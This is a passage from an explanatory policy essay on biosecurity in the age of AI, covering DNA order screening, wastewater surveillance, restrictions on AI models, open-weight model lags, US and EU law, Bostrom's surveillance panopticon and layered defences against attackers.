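Biology looks worse for defenders. A 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, concluded that attackers currently have the advantage in most respects, though not in access to tools and knowledge. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) expect AI to make this worse. They argue that AI's help with laboratory work and design may improve as fast as computing has, while the physical infrastructure that protects people from disease can't grow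 that fast.

This worry is reasonable for preparations that haven't started. But attackers need physical things too, and the Cambridge trial suggests that better advice doesn't turn quickly into laboratory results. Defenders can also build their physical protection years in advance, in the open and with public money, which attackers can't do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning helps to show which protections are worth building. There are far too many possible pathogens for anyone to prepare a vaccine against each. Masks, clean indoor air and general-purpose detection work against many pathogens, including some that nobody has identified yet. The number of people and buildings to protect is large but finite, so a country could in principle cover most of them with these measures.

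A little more protection from masks and filtered air can determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Cutting transmission by half would lower that number to 1.5, so the epidemic would still grow, but more slowly. If the cut were 70 per cent, each person would infect only 0.9 others on average and the epidemic would shrink.

Early detection is powerful because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a country that notices an outbreak 20 days sooner has one sixteenth as many cases to handle. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early, because infected people shed pathogens into it before they see a doctor. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends widespread genetic sequencing and pathogen surveillance as part of a national programme against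 all biological threats.

Money is a recurring obstacle. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, reports that the national wastewater monitoring system began on emergency funding and has never had a permanent budget. Governments pay for detection after a disaster, too late for the emergency that prompted the spending, and then lose interest. The study proposes a trust fund, like the one that pays for American highways. It also proposes that, within five years, priority samples be sequenced by the next day for sites that cover 80 per cent of the population.

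Detection also puts privacy at risk, because sewage contains human DNA. A sample from a whole city reveals little about any one person, but a sample from a single prison or student residence might reveal more. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose requiring laboratories to remove human sequences and barring the police, employers and insurers from using the data unless a law expressly allows it.

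AI could also speed up the response to an outbreak. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) suggests it could help scientists understand a new virus, develop a vaccine or treatment sooner, and diagnose patients more reliably. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. But better design would shorten only part of the work. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took most of the eleven months before American regulators authorised the vaccine.

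Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose speeding up manufacturing with a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines agree to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency. Biotechnology companies would promise a share of their production and computing capacity, and the government would pay them to stay ready. Such schemes are easy to cut because in most years the government would appear to be paying for nothing.

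### Checking orders for DNA

Vaccines and masks limit the harm once a pathogen is spreading, while screening DNA orders is meant to stop an attack earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. This approach is attractive because a fairly small number of suppliers serve many laboratories, and honest customers need hardly notice the checks.

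*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what success would look like by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get their DNA cheaply and easily. This last condition matters because slowing medical research could cause more deaths than screening prevented.

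Screening protects best against people who depend on commercial suppliers. A state can make its own DNA, and a trusted scientist at a respected institution would pass a customer check. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new American rules, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or not.

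### What restrictions on AI models achieve

All the leading AI companies restrict dangerous capabilities in some way, though none practises relinquishment as Joy meant it. They use three main methods. Safeguards, such as filters and account bans, limit what a model will do for its users. With staged access, a company gives its most dangerous capabilities only to people it has vetted. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less of it.

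Anthropic's investigations showed that safeguards can block particular requests without stopping the people who make them. Staged access goes further by making access depend on who is asking. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic said in August that protein design and some other research abilities in its most capable model were not available for general use.

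Scientists could protect biological data in a similar way. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a proposal with five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Data at the lowest level would stay open. As the risk rose, users would have to register, then prove their identity and affiliation, and then get approval for their research. At the top level, the government would review the results, and researchers would analyse the data in a secure system without downloading it.

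These measures slow honest research. Biologists share data freely because it helps them cure diseases, and a student at a little-known university will find it harder than a Harvard professor to prove that she is trustworthy. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that tiers could limit the damage to research if they applied only to the data most open to misuse. That is sensible, but whoever decides which data those are will sometimes be wrong.

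In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement.

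Removing a model's ability to hack is probably hard, because a model that is very good at programming already knows most of what hacking requires. Removal may work better for specialised knowledge with few ordinary uses. Unlike filters, it changes the model itself, so it doesn't rely on a company to monitor every conversation. It therefore matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't see what users do with them or withdraw them if something goes wrong.

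Open-weight models are close behind the best models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure measures the lag in dangerous biology, which could be longer or shorter.

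If these gaps persist, restrictions on closed models alone will keep a given ability scarce for months rather than decades. The delay still helps if defenders use it well, because a software company with six months' warning can repair many flaws. But if nothing else changes, the restriction only postpones the problem, as does any single reduction in p while the number of capable people keeps growing.

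No one has shown that a single restriction is enough. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends combining measures such as removing information, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, and paying people who report safety problems. It also recommends better disease surveillance and stronger enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, which would help even if every restriction on AI failed.

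### The law at the end of 2026

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. 王 reports that under a new national policy, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. This had been voluntary. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so they will not all apply until October 2027.

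The policy is a condition of federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded work in the United States or anybody abroad. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes it and hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, but is unsure whether NIST, the standards agency that must make it work, will get the money to do so. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the requirement to everyone else and that the necessary legislative text already exists.

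Other American rules on dangerous biology are stricter but narrower. Laboratories that hold any organism on a federal list must have security plans that the government reviews. Oversight of risky experiments is less settled. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the policy on them, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found in August 2026 that the office still hadn't published the revision.

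*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. This would be much quicker than diplomacy, but it depends on the American market remaining too important for suppliers to give up.

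California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm since August 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. The United States had no comparable federal law that summer, when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues called for one with compulsory testing before release and incident reporting.

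Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also discuss making developers liable for harm. One option borrows from the law on wild animals, under which someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. It is a weaker incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because no company could compensate millions of victims, so they treat liability as a backstop to safety rules.

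### Watching everybody

Bostrom considers all such measures partial because they suit particular technologies. He worries about a technology that many people could use with only common materials. He thinks states would need the ability to stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack with it.

As an illustration, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the wearer does something suspicious, the system alerts a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at 140 dollars a person per year, the world could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of its income, and that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

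He doesn't say anyone should build it, and he lists many of the objections: despots could use it to prevent rebellion, intolerant majorities could use it to hunt down people who live differently, and everyone might become duller and more careful. Even a system that its owners kept switched off would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever next came to power. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must all agree before anyone can see a recording, but admits it isn't clear how well this would work.

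The benefits of surveillance are less certain than its harms. If, as Bostrom guesses, at least one person in a million would destroy civilization if they could, that is about 8,000 people. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. If each of the eight could kill a million people, the system would cut the potential death toll from 8 billion to 8 million. If any one of them could kill everyone, the system would achieve almost nothing. Surveillance is therefore most valuable against technologies that could kill many people but not everyone, and it must be almost perfect to protect against those that could kill everyone.

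Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand, that would be 8 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which is only a tenth of that number. Imprisonment might also make some of those 8 million want to destroy civilization.

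A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe, since it would be a permanent loss of humanity's future. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent over a century. If constant surveillance removed all of that risk but brought a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it would raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe. Nobody knows either number well. Bostrom replies that a careful system, built in calm times, might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. That is possible, but people who want power have always been able to make a similar argument.

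Domestic surveillance also does nothing to stop a government from attacking another country. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on states with strong control over their own citizens. He thinks the world would also need effective global governance, partly to compel states that refused to watch their people, including those that refused out of respect for privacy. For now he favours modest steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers and checks on customers who buy biotechnology supplies. The new American policy requires similar customer checks.

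### Resilience and defence in layers

Resilience limits the damage from attacks that surveillance fails to stop. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they're right, societies have some time to adapt, and the most useful reforms are to institutions.

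In the product N × a × p × H, resilience mainly reduces H. Its great advantage is that it works even if nobody knows who the attacker is or what he wants. Backups restore a hospital's computers whether a criminal or a faulty update disabled them, and clean air protects people from both a laboratory leak and ordinary influenza. Resilience also poses little threat to liberty. Its weakness is that some attacks will still happen, so it offers little protection if one of them could kill a large part of humanity before anyone responded.

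Resilience may also discourage attacks. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that fast responses to outbreaks can do this. A government gains little from releasing a disease that its enemy can contain in weeks, and may fear that the disease would spread to its own people. Someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible may still attack, but would probably kill fewer.

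The RAND report that Guerra led, summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), bases its whole strategy on this difference between attackers. It considers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and sorts attackers into six kinds, from a poorly funded individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Restrictions on information and materials may stop an individual with little training. They mostly won't stop a state, which can supply itself, but others can deter a state because it has cities, an economy and leaders who want to stay alive.

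The report therefore proposes nine overlapping defences, so that one may catch what another misses. Some control access to information and materials, some look for signs of misuse, and some aim to deter. The average strength of such layers can overstate their combined protection. Suppose untrained individuals make half of 100 attempts and states make the other half, and each of four layers stops 90 per cent of the individuals' attempts but only 10 per cent of the states'. About 33 attempts would get past all four layers, virtually all of them from states, whereas the average of 50 per cent stopped per layer would imply only about six. Four more layers of the same kind would still let about 22 through. Deterrence has to provide most of the protection against states.

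Deterrence requires knowing who was responsible for an attack, which is much harder with a disease than with a missile. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe American research that has shown in principle how to trace an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, but no agency has a working system yet. The United Nations can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but has never done so for a biological event. The origin of COVID-19 has been disputed for nearly seven years, which suggests that an investigation could also go unresolved for years if the government concerned didn't cooperate.

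The layers could also be more useful together. An AI company may see an odd series of questions and a DNA supplier an odd order, and neither may think it worth reporting. ScholarPeer says pooling such signs could expose a pattern, though this too would mean collecting information about many innocent people. Several of the nine defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, anyone will be able to download something better than today's best model well before then.
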